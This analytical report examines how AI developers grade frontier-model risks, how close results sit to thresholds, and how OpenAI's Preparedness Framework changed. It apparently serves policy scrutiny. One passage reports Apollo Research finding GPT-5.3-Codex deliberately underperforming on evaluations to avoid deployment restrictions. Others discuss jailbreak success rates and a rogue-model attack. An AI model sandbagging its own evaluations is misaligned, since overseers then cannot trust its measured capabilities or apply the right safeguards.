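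The number of grades the regulator can believe depends on how much its interests differ from the developer's. If the developer wants restrictions only 0.04 lower than the regulator does, up to four grades can be believable. If it wants them 0.25 lower or more, the regulator can't believe any grade. This result supports coarse scales only when nobody can check the developer's claims. The regulator would still prefer an honest exact number, and it could believe finer reports if outsiders could repeat the tests or a court could punish false statements.

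Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* (2018) starts from a different problem. Companies with mediocre results may avoid being graded at all. Suppose the quality of companies' risk management is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a certificate costs as much as 40 points of reputation are worth. If the certificate gives an exact score, only companies above 80 apply. The companies that stay away average 40, so a company at 80 would gain 40 points by applying, which just covers the cost. The public can't tell the other four-fifths of companies apart.

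Now suppose the certificate shows only that a company scored above 50. Companies with a certificate average 75 and those without average 25, so getting one is worth 50 points, and every company above 50 applies. The public no longer learns the best companies' exact scores, but it can tell the top half from the bottom half. The average squared error of its guesses, a standard measure of how wrong they are, falls by about half. If a certificate cost only 20 points, however, exact scores would inform the public better than this pass mark, because many more companies would accept them.

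This argument applies better to voluntary certificates for risk management than to OpenAI's capability grades. OpenAI has committed to assessing every frontier model it plans to release, so a coarser scale wouldn't bring in more models. A coarser scale could matter for smaller developers that can choose whether to be assessed.

Dubey and Geanakoplos's *Grading exams* (2010) argues that coarse grades can motivate more effort than exact scores. Suppose a strong student scores 90 with hard work and 80 without, while a weak student can reach 60 at most. If the students care only about rank, exact scores give the strong student no reason to work, since 80 is already enough to come first. If an A starts at 85 and everything from 55 to 84 is a B, the strong student has to work to stay ahead. A maturity rating might motivate a leading company in the same way, if it cares about its rank and can't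 raise its grade without doing the work. The argument has little force for a capability grade, since nobody wants developers to compete to build a more dangerous model.

### Could a probability replace the grade?

Critics of ordinal scales often recommend estimating risk directly. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative methods. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a quantitative method used in computer security, separates how often losses happen from how large they are. It then breaks frequency down into how often attackers try and how likely they are to succeed, which depends on their ability and the strength of the defences.

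A developer could estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse in a similar way. Suppose it expects 200 capable groups to try to misuse a model in a year, 1% of them to get past the safeguards, 5% of those to carry out a successful attack, and 1% of successful attacks to cause severe harm. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly probability of severe harm of about 0.1%. If the true percentages are each three times higher, the probability is about 2.7%. Both results fall within the invented High band from the start of this section, so the estimate may be little more precise than the grade.

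There is evidence for some of these inputs. Police records, threat intelligence and a company's own records of banned accounts give some idea of how many people try. Past attacks help show what a serious one requires. OpenAI studied earlier cyber incidents involving severe harm and found that all of them required skill in finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. Controlled experiments can measure how much a model helps people with a laboratory task or a simulated attack.

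Tests of safeguards also produce numbers, but these are easy to misread. OpenAI reported that in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking and Sol refused 59%. The remaining 8.5% for Astra is not an attacker's overall chance of success, partly because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that could stop an attacker, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

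The last step, from a successful attack to a catastrophe, has the least evidence. If a type of model has been in use for three years without causing a catastrophe, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above about 63%. Ruling out a yearly probability above 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Developers would therefore have to rely on expert judgement, and experts may disagree by a factor of ten or more.

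A company could also game a probability, perhaps more easily than a grade. If it lowered each of the three percentages in the example by 30%, every figure would still look reasonable, but the final estimate would fall by about two-thirds. It could also define severe harm more narrowly, choose a shorter period, or report each model separately. Ten models with a yearly risk of 0.1% each sound safer than one company with a risk of about 1%. Outsiders could rarely prove such an estimate wrong, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the true risk is 0.1% or 1%.

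Numbers don't remove the boundary either. If a company promises to stop above 1%, an estimate of 1.1% creates the same temptation to adjust the result as a test score just above a line. A probability is still more useful than a grade like "High" if the company publishes the range and the assumptions, because critics can then dispute a particular input and recalculate the risk. For example, someone who thinks that 5% of groups would get past the safeguards, rather than 1%, can work out that the risk is five times as high.

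There isn't yet enough evidence to use the probability of a catastrophe, instead of a grade, to decide when safeguards are needed. But developers can forecast more common events, and outsiders can check those forecasts. For example, a company could predict how many serious jailbreaks outside testers will find in the first month after a launch. If it keeps predicting two and the testers keep finding 20, readers will have good reason to doubt its estimates of rarer events too.

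## Do developers keep results just short of a boundary?

Nobody has published proof that an AI developer deliberately kept a model's result below the threshold for a higher grade. Developers have an incentive to do so because lower grades are cheaper for them. In some close cases, they relied on tests or interpretations of their own rules that led to the lower grade. In others, they chose the higher one.

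### What the incentive predicts

Suppose a company grades a model High if it scores 60 or more on a test, and avoiding that grade is worth 9 units of profit. The company can lower the measured score by d points at a cost of d² units. A one-point reduction costs 1 unit and might take only a slightly worse prompt, while a five-point reduction costs 25 units because staff would notice and might object.

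The company gains by lowering a score when d² is less than 9, so it does this for every model less than 3 points above the line. A model at 62 needs a shift of just over 2 points, which loses the company about 4 units and saves it 9. A model at 64 needs a shift of more than 4 points, which would lose the company over 16 units, so it accepts the High grade.

If developers kept results just short of a boundary, scores across many models would show a gap above it and a cluster below it. Suppose the boundary is 60 and, before any gaming, ten models fall in each one-point band. If developers then brought every score between 60 and 63 down to just under 60, the number of models in that range would fall from 30 to none, and the number between 59 and 60 would rise from ten to 40.

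The gap widens more slowly than the stakes rise. If avoiding the grade were worth 36 units, four times as much as before, the company would shift models up to 6 points above the line instead of 3. If the stakes stayed the same but the risk of discovery quadrupled the downside of every shift, the company would shift only models up to 1.5 points above the line.

A company can also get a lower score without changing the test or faking a result, by repeating the test and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at the line, and random noise is as likely to push its score up as down. Three tests will all land above the line 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the company has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one score below it. If the model's true score is instead above the line by one standard deviation of the noise, a single test lands below the line only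 16% of the time, but at least one of ten tests does so 82% of the time.

Some of OpenAI's scoring methods instead make a model look more dangerous than its average performance would suggest. In its Cyber Range test of simulated network attacks, OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 81% of the time.

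### Close calls in the tests

OpenAI has described several of its grades as close to a boundary. In GPT-4o's system card, from August 2024, it called the model's persuasion grade a borderline Medium. That was the higher of the two possible grades, but OpenAI could release a Medium model as freely as a Low one.

The line for High did matter, and several models landed just below it. In February 2025, OpenAI graded its research agent, deep research, Medium in biology but warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, a capability it would have graded High. In November, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but expected its models to cross that line soon. A developer trying to hide a near miss would be unlikely to announce it, but the warnings don't show that the grades were right.

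GPT-5.2-Codex may have stayed below High because it scored three percentage points lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran the newer model on 34 challenges three times each, for 102 attempts. If it tested both models this way, they were about three successful attempts apart, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. OpenAI did not publish the cut-off, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of it or by how much.

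Weak elicitation could also keep a model's results below a line. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had specially trained for misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on version 2, alleges that OpenAI ignored this promise. It also criticises the company for treating its results as a lower bound on a model's ability without adding a safety buffer. A lower bound can't show that a model is below a line. Suppose better prompts and extra training could add up to 8 points to a model's score. If the line is at 60, a model that scores 55 might be capable of 63, and only a score below 52 rules out the higher grade.

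This criticism makes OpenAI's early low grades less certain, but it isn't evidence of gaming. To show gaming, a critic would need evidence that OpenAI put less effort into testing when a model was near a boundary. By 2026, some testers were quite persistent. When GPT-5.3-Codex gave up on one of Irregular's hacking challenges, for example, they made it continue.

A result from xAI, which makes the Grok models, was even closer to a boundary. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes xAI's rule against deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking and calls it an honesty rate, but it is presumably the share of answers in which the model lied, since the rule limits lying.

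A one-point margin is what the incentive model predicts, but it could easily be luck. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model whose true rate of lying is 50% would score 49% or less about 27% of the time. A week after publishing the limit, xAI had also released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. If xAI can exempt a model this way, it has little need to lower the model's score by a point or two.

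Developers can also avoid a result by deciding that a model doesn't need a new assessment. Google promised new evaluations for updates that materially increase performance. In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues, Google first said that its existing evaluations still applied, then added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which she takes as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Google's further tests may have been adequate, but nobody outside the company could see the results when the update launched.

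A model might lower its own score. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall, but underperformance of this kind could cluster results just below a boundary without any decision by the developer.

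### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. If true, this would also violate California's SB-53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI had already treated the model as High in cybersecurity, so the dispute was over a safeguard that this grade was supposed to trigger. The safeguard protects against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

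In version 2, OpenAI lists the consequences of each grade in a table. For High in cybersecurity, the table requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use inside the company, and sets no other condition. But the next column, which explains the risk, describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that a model graded High therefore needs the safeguards only if it also has this ability. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called the table's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

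In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law, and that the company said neither its tests nor its internal experts had found long-range autonomy in the model. In the same article, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, came to the same conclusion.

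The text supports the critics, though not decisively. Version 2 lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that a model without autonomy still has to meet the requirement but can do so more easily. However, a separate table calls for a misalignment report when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High grade in any category. For cybersecurity, that rule would be largely redundant if High alone required the safeguards. The early commentary on version 2 had also described it as unclear whether the safeguards depended on autonomy, so OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity to defend this release.

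OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. It graded the model High in cybersecurity only as a precaution. Yet it treated long-range autonomy as absent because the model hadn't demonstrated it, even though OpenAI had no robust tests or threshold for that ability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench.

The same system card contained some evidence of autonomy. OpenAI thought the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the rule. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm well enough to count as one.

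OpenAI's reading kept the model on the side of the boundary that requires fewer safeguards, but that counts as boundary gaming only if the company chose the reading for that reason. The note in the system card can't establish this, because a team that had always understood the rule this way would have written the same note. Drafts or messages from before the release could show the company's reason. California's attorney general declined at the time to confirm or deny any investigation. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI for allegedly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, but the case described in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, not GPT-5.3-Codex.

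That attack, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, led to a similar argument about the Critical threshold. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Calvin thought the attack appeared to meet the threshold, as did Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project. A Critical grade would have required a halt in development. Johnston also thought the grade could be disputed, because one route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have been severe enough.

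OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the grade and said that it was conducting a review. A model can also reach Critical by attacking a hardened target in a new way when given only a general goal. The critics had a reasonable case under this second route, but it depends on whether Hugging Face counts as hardened and the attack as new. If OpenAI was trying to avoid the Critical grade, it stopped within two weeks of Nolan's article, when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. When it released Astra, it also accepted that the model's hacking ability and autonomy together required safeguards for internal use.

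### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model scored too high on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 people surveyed believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it.

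Staff who use a model every day probably know more about its weaknesses than any test reveals. The question was also fairly demanding, because it covered the near future and allowed for better tools. But 16 people is a small sample. If 17% of a large staff had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still have had a 5% chance of including none of them. A larger survey wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the respondents worked for the company that a higher grade would burden.

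According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's policy, said that earlier versions put the company under enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. He didn't think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is good evidence that the incentive exists, because it comes from an insider and doesn't flatter the company. But he is a less reliable witness on whether Anthropic resisted the pressure, since he was involved in the policy.

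Anthropic also gained less from staying below this threshold because it still published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 could sabotage its work, the kind of document that crossing the threshold would have required. The survey is weak evidence for a low grade, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic manipulated the result.

### Is an automated intern below High?

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with the researchers' situation in 2024.

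On 3 September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra below High in this category. On the debugging test, Astra solved 32 of 41 problems (78%) from OpenAI's own research. OpenAI has not published the threshold. If it was 80%, Astra missed it by one problem, and if it was 95%, Astra missed it by seven.

Three days later, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements.

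The grade and the announcement are compatible under the written threshold. An intern is less skilled than a mid-career engineer, and a system can do some well-defined tasks without helping every researcher as much as an engineer would. But the gap is smaller than it seems from the job titles. A mid-career assistant also works under direction, so needing human direction doesn't keep a system below High. And a system can work on many tasks at once, which a human intern can't.

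Suppose each task would take a researcher 24 hours, the system succeeds half the time, and setting up and checking each attempt takes the researcher 4 hours. Each attempt then saves 12 hours on average, or 8 after subtracting setup and checking. A researcher who starts five tasks a week gains 40 hours, about as much as a full-time engineer would provide, but one who starts two gains only 16. The same system could therefore be above or below High, depending on how much researchers use it.

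To show which side of the line Astra is on, OpenAI would need to measure how much more its researchers get done with it. The five tests it reported instead cover debugging, writing efficient code for OpenAI's hardware, training a small language model, improving an existing model and solving machine-learning competition problems. These are reasonable proxies for research skill, but a model could do well on all five and still save researchers little time, or do worse and save them a lot. The grade is consistent with the announcement, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show that the grade is correct.

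Under the incentive model, OpenAI also had almost nothing to gain from keeping this grade low. In version 2, a High grade in AI self-improvement requires only stronger security controls, which Astra already needed because of its grades in biology and cybersecurity. A High grade might still have alarmed the public or regulators, since OpenAI describes it as a sign that AI self-improvement may be starting to accelerate.

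### Why developers sometimes choose the higher grade

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. It couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it accepted the burden of stricter security and stronger filters against misuse. A company determined to keep its models below every threshold could have cited the lack of proof and delayed the protections.

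OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model failed all of Irregular's long attack scenarios. In the firm's tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, it succeeded 72% of the time, slightly less than its predecessor's 75%. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for the lower grade, but it relied on its own three tests, where the model had passed all the indicative thresholds.

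The higher grade limited what OpenAI could sell. Fortune (2026) reported that the company held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and restricted sensitive security work to vetted professionals. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says monitors send high-risk requests to a less capable model, though the company expected this to affect only a very small share of use.

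These decisions are the best evidence against the idea that developers always keep results below a line. But a High grade is much less of a burden than a Critical one, because OpenAI can still release the model once its safeguards are ready. OpenAI had been preparing those safeguards for months before it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, so much of the work was already done. Staying below High may have been worth 1 or 2 units rather than 9, so the company's caution at that line is weak evidence of what it would do when a grade is more of a burden. Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI graded it Critical even though that placed a considerable burden on the company.

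A higher grade can also bring benefits, including publicity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the High grade for GPT-5.3-Codex himself, and customers may take such a grade as proof that a model is powerful. If staying below the line saves 9 units but crossing it brings publicity worth 5, the net value of staying below is 4, and the company would lower the scores only of models up to 2 points above the line. If the publicity is worth 13 units, the company would rather be above the line and would raise the scores of models up to 2 points below it, so the cluster would appear above the line.

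There is little direct evidence that publicity affected any of these grades. Altman's announcement is consistent with OpenAI wanting attention or simply wanting to be open about a risk. Restrictions on access are better evidence of caution than the label, because the company gives something up by imposing them. But a limited release can also help the company commercially if it makes a product seem more valuable.

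Fear of blame may also lead developers to grade a model High. If criminals then used the model for a major attack, the company could at least show that it had taken precautions, rather than having to explain why it had left out the safeguards. This fear encourages caution, but it also gives developers a reason to apply the label even when they doubt that the model has crossed the threshold.

### Why nobody can test for a cluster yet

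Researchers in some other fields have thousands of comparable scores and can look directly for a cluster below a line. AI developers have published only a handful of close calls. If five close calls were each equally likely to fall on either side of the line, the chance that all five would fall below it would be about 3% (0.5⁵). But an investigator who checked 20 combinations of developer and risk category, each with five close calls, would have about a 47% chance of finding at least one with all five below the line by luck.

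A small sample could also miss real gaming. If developers manipulated enough results that 70% of close calls fell below the line, all five close calls would land there only about 17% of the time. An investigator would need roughly 40 close calls to have a good chance of detecting a bias of that size.

What counts as close is also a matter of judgment. Astra's biology results are among the few that OpenAI has published next to their thresholds. The table gives the higher score where OpenAI published more than one, and for the High tests it counts refusals as correct answers. The percentages in the last column are only a rough guide, because the tests use different units.

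| What the test covers | Grade | Astra's score | Indicative threshold | Distance from threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that have gone wrong | High | 63% | 31% | 104% above |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | High | 45% | 54% | 16% below |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | High | 90% | 80% | 13% above |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | High | 63% | 36% | 74% above |
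| Assembly of a virus's outer shell | Critical | 0.53 | 0.60 | 12% below |
| Mutations in a human protein | Critical | 0.40 | 0.60 | 33% below |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.45 | 0.75 | 40% below |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | Critical | 12.6 | 9.4 | 34% short |

If a close call is a score within 15% of the threshold, there are two, one above and one below. If the limit is 20%, there are three, two of them below. Neither count is useful evidence of gaming. The eight results also aren't independent, because they all come from one model, whose strengths and weaknesses may affect several of them at once.

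Even a clear cluster of results just below a boundary could have an innocent explanation. A developer might release a model before it reaches the next grade, and postpone further training until the safeguards for that grade are ready. Many models would then score just below the boundary even though nobody had altered a test or hidden a result. To tell this apart from gaming, an investigator would need to see when the company ran each test, how many times, and which results it left out.

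Developers rarely publish that information. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all its thresholds in cybersecurity, but didn't say what they were. Some grades may also be missing. Under the separate framework that OpenAI adopted in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, each new model should get a risk level from one to three in each of four categories. The Midas Project claimed in September that OpenAI hadn't published these levels for GPT-5.6 or Astra, according to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law and said it publishes its results in its system cards and safety frameworks.

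## Have developers changed what the grades mean?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all changed their scales, so the same model could get different grades under the old and new wording. OpenAI made the most extensive changes to its grades in April 2025, when it replaced the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2. Many of these changes favoured the company, but the one that mattered most for Astra made the Critical grade easier to reach.

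### OpenAI's two versions compared

In the table, a change is stricter if OpenAI has to act sooner or do more, and looser if it can wait longer or do less. Making a threshold easier to reach is therefore a stricter change, because more models trigger the safeguards.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the grades | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical | Unclear |
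| Condition for release | Grade of Medium or below after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Unclear |
| Biology and chemistry, High | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or helps an expert develop a new one | Helps people with basic training create a known threat | Looser |
| Baseline for that help | Existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines | Tools available in 2021 | Stricter |
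| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or completes the whole process without human intervention | The route about "anyone" is gone, and the last route covers only biology | Looser |
| Cybersecurity, High | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets alone, or carries out a detailed attack plan alone | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Unclear, probably stricter |
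| Cybersecurity, Critical | Exploits zero-days across all software projects, or devises new attacks on hardened targets | Exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems; the second route is unchanged | Stricter |
| AI research, High | Completes open-ended tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career assistant | Unclear, probably looser |
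| AI research, Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Looser |
| Surviving and replicating without much human help | Critical | Research category with no grades | Looser |
| Persuasion | Four grades | Outside the framework | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Four grades | Research category with no grades | Looser |
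| Developing a Critical model | Safeguards must bring the grade down to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | Unclear |
| Competitors' releases | No exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under some conditions | Looser |
| Protection against misaligned models | Evidence of alignment for Critical models | Safeguards also apply to heavy internal use of models graded High in cybersecurity | Stricter |
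| When to test | Whenever effective computing power more than doubles, among other times | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Looser |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scorecard tests | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible | Looser |

Nine of these 17 changes are looser, three are stricter and five are unclear. The count is only a rough guide, because changing one threshold that a model is about to cross can matter more than changing several that no model is near.

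### Why OpenAI removed Low and Medium

OpenAI said it removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. Low never triggered any safeguards. Medium appeared in the release rule, but only as the highest grade a model could have and still be released. "Medium or below" means the same as "below High", so removing Medium did not by itself let OpenAI release a more dangerous model.

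The change did leave readers with less information. In 2023, OpenAI had argued that tracking several levels would help it get ahead of growing threats and choose better-tailored safeguards. One sign of Medium ability in cybersecurity was that a model more than doubled attackers' productivity on important tasks. If one model made attackers 10% more productive and its successor made them three times as productive, the second would be Medium on the old scale and the first might be Low. On the new scale, both would be below High, so the published result wouldn't change.

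OpenAI has sometimes filled this gap with written warnings, as when it said in November 2025 that its models would soon reach High in cybersecurity. Such a warning can be more informative than a grade of Medium. But OpenAI decides when to give one, whereas the old scorecard was supposed to show a grade in every category.

### From a second grade to a judgement about safeguards

Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI was supposed to set the post-mitigation grade by repeating its capability tests with the safeguards in place. In version 2 of the rules, OpenAI calls this approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately.

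OpenAI has a good argument. Astra's refusals in the test of remote attacks might have earned it a low post-mitigation grade, but a criminal with a reliable jailbreak could still have used its Critical abilities. The 2023 rules did call for testers to look for the worst known case, so careful testers would have tried jailbreaks too, but the rules didn't specify how hard to try.

Version 2 asks staff to list the ways a model could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and decide how to measure whether those safeguards work. They also set an efficacy threshold, the result a safeguard needs to achieve.

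The weakness is that OpenAI hasn't published a definition of "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objects that OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be in its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Suppose OpenAI wants a filter to stop 99% of dangerous requests, and tests show it stops 97%. The company could lower the target to 95% without changing the framework.

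Fortune (2025) made the change sound larger than it was when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously refusing to release anything above "medium risk". The old limit applied to a model's grade after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with High abilities if its safeguards brought the grade down to Medium. High in version 2 ignores safeguards, so the two limits apply to different things, and nobody outside the company can tell which allows more risk.

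### What OpenAI stopped grading

Version 2 tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents these five criteria as a way to focus on the risks that matter most.

OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet the criteria, but didn't say which ones persuasion failed. It argued that many of the risks need society-wide solutions. It also said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

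*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on thezvi's blog, accepts that society must respond too but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. It also quotes an assessment by OpenAI's o3 model, which called the argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a research category. A model's opinion is weak evidence, but OpenAI's 2023 text supports the criticism by describing Critical persuasion as a "powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which sounds both severe and new.

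OpenAI's reasoning works better for the lower grades. A model that writes as persuasively as a newspaper columnist might do gradual harm that people can notice and counter, and that kind of harm fits poorly in a framework about thousands of deaths. But OpenAI could have dropped those grades and kept Critical. Its restrictions on political use don't replace a capability threshold, because they don't require OpenAI to test a model's persuasive power before release or to delay one that is too persuasive.

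OpenAI later returned to harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties. The company notes that this framework and the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reader now has to check which document a grade comes from.

For nuclear and radiological threats, OpenAI's reason was that much of the relevant information is classified, so it can't fully study a model's ability to help build a nuclear weapon. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Both points are reasonable, but a risk can be large even if it is hard to measure. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about these weapons. If it finds that a model can provide serious help, the suggested response is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

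OpenAI also divided its old category of model autonomy into three parts. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category and moved the other two, long-range autonomy and the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown, to research status. It said that the threat models for those two were not mature enough.

In 2023, OpenAI would have graded a model Critical if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal instructions. Under version 2, the suggested response to discovering that ability is to make it a tracked category, so OpenAI would start setting thresholds only after it had found the danger. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed a similar problem, because OpenAI had to decide whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy without having set a threshold for it.

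### Thresholds that are easier or harder to reach

OpenAI now defines High as an ability that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical as one that creates a new kind of route. This explains why it removed one of the old criteria for Critical in biology and chemistry. A model that helps people with no training make a known weapon makes an existing danger more common but doesn't create a new one. Such a model would have been Critical in 2023 and would be High now, so OpenAI would need safeguards before releasing it but wouldn't have to halt its development.

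The distinction is coherent, but giving anyone the ability to make a known weapon is no less dangerous than it was in 2023. A model could therefore get a lower grade without becoming any safer.

OpenAI also removed one of the ways a model could be graded High. In 2023, a model was High if it helped an expert develop a new biological or chemical threat, even a weak one. OpenAI wanted to catch such models because a weak new threat could be an early sign of a catastrophic one. Under version 2, helping experts counts only if the new threat is highly dangerous, and the model is then graded Critical. A model that helps experts develop weak new threats, but doesn't help novices, no longer reaches either grade.

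OpenAI made Critical easier to reach in cybersecurity. Under the 2023 wording, a model could reach it by exploiting zero-days in all software projects or by devising new attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI has since changed the first condition to exploiting zero-days in many hardened critical systems. Any model that met the old condition would also meet the new one, but a model can meet the new one without being able to exploit all software. Astra failed to break into 12 of 22 pieces of software in one of OpenAI's tests, so under the 2023 wording it could have reached Critical only by devising new attacks on hardened targets.

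OpenAI lowered this threshold more than a year before it graded Astra. At least one critic, thezvi, had argued in 2023 that the Critical thresholds seemed too high.

The new thresholds for self-improvement are probably harder to reach. The old High threshold described what a model could do, while the new one depends on how much it helps researchers, so a capable model that staff rarely use may not reach it. Reaching High also has weaker consequences. In 2023, a model still rated High after safeguards could not be released, but version 2 requires only stronger security.

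One route to Critical in this category is a speed-up in AI research. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 taking four weeks instead of about 20. The faster pace would have to be sustainable for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm it, about three generations of models would have passed before the halt began. OpenAI calls this speed-up a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but it doesn't explain how it would recognise one.

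The fixed baselines are a clear improvement. Suppose each new model makes a novice 20% more likely to succeed in making a weapon than the previous model did. Testers who compare each model only with the last one will keep finding a 20% increase, even though a novice using the fifth model is about 2.5 times as likely (1.2⁵) to succeed as one using the tools available before the first. Version 2 uses tools from 2021 as the baseline for biology and chemistry, which stops a long series of small increases from looking harmless.

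The 2024 baseline for AI research works in the same way, but it will become harder to use. Testers can still limit volunteers to tools that were available in 2021, but they can't now measure how productive OpenAI's researchers were in 2024. They will have to rely on old records and people's memories.

### Fewer fixed checks

OpenAI also gained more freedom to decide how and when to test. The 2023 rules called for versions of a model trained for misuse, but version 2 suggests such training only when outsiders could do it themselves, for example because OpenAI plans to publish the weights. Testing without this training is a sensible way to imitate most attackers, who can't retrain a model on OpenAI's servers, but it is less useful for judging what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

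OpenAI says it needs more automated tests because it now releases better models more often. The Decoder noted that version 2 came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests can cover more models in less time, but OpenAI set no minimum period for the slower expert reviews.

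It also gave lower priority to safety drills, which the 2023 rules had recommended at least yearly, and replaced them with continuous attempts to break its safeguards. But employees gained the right to request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with some limits on sensitive information.

### The exception for competitors

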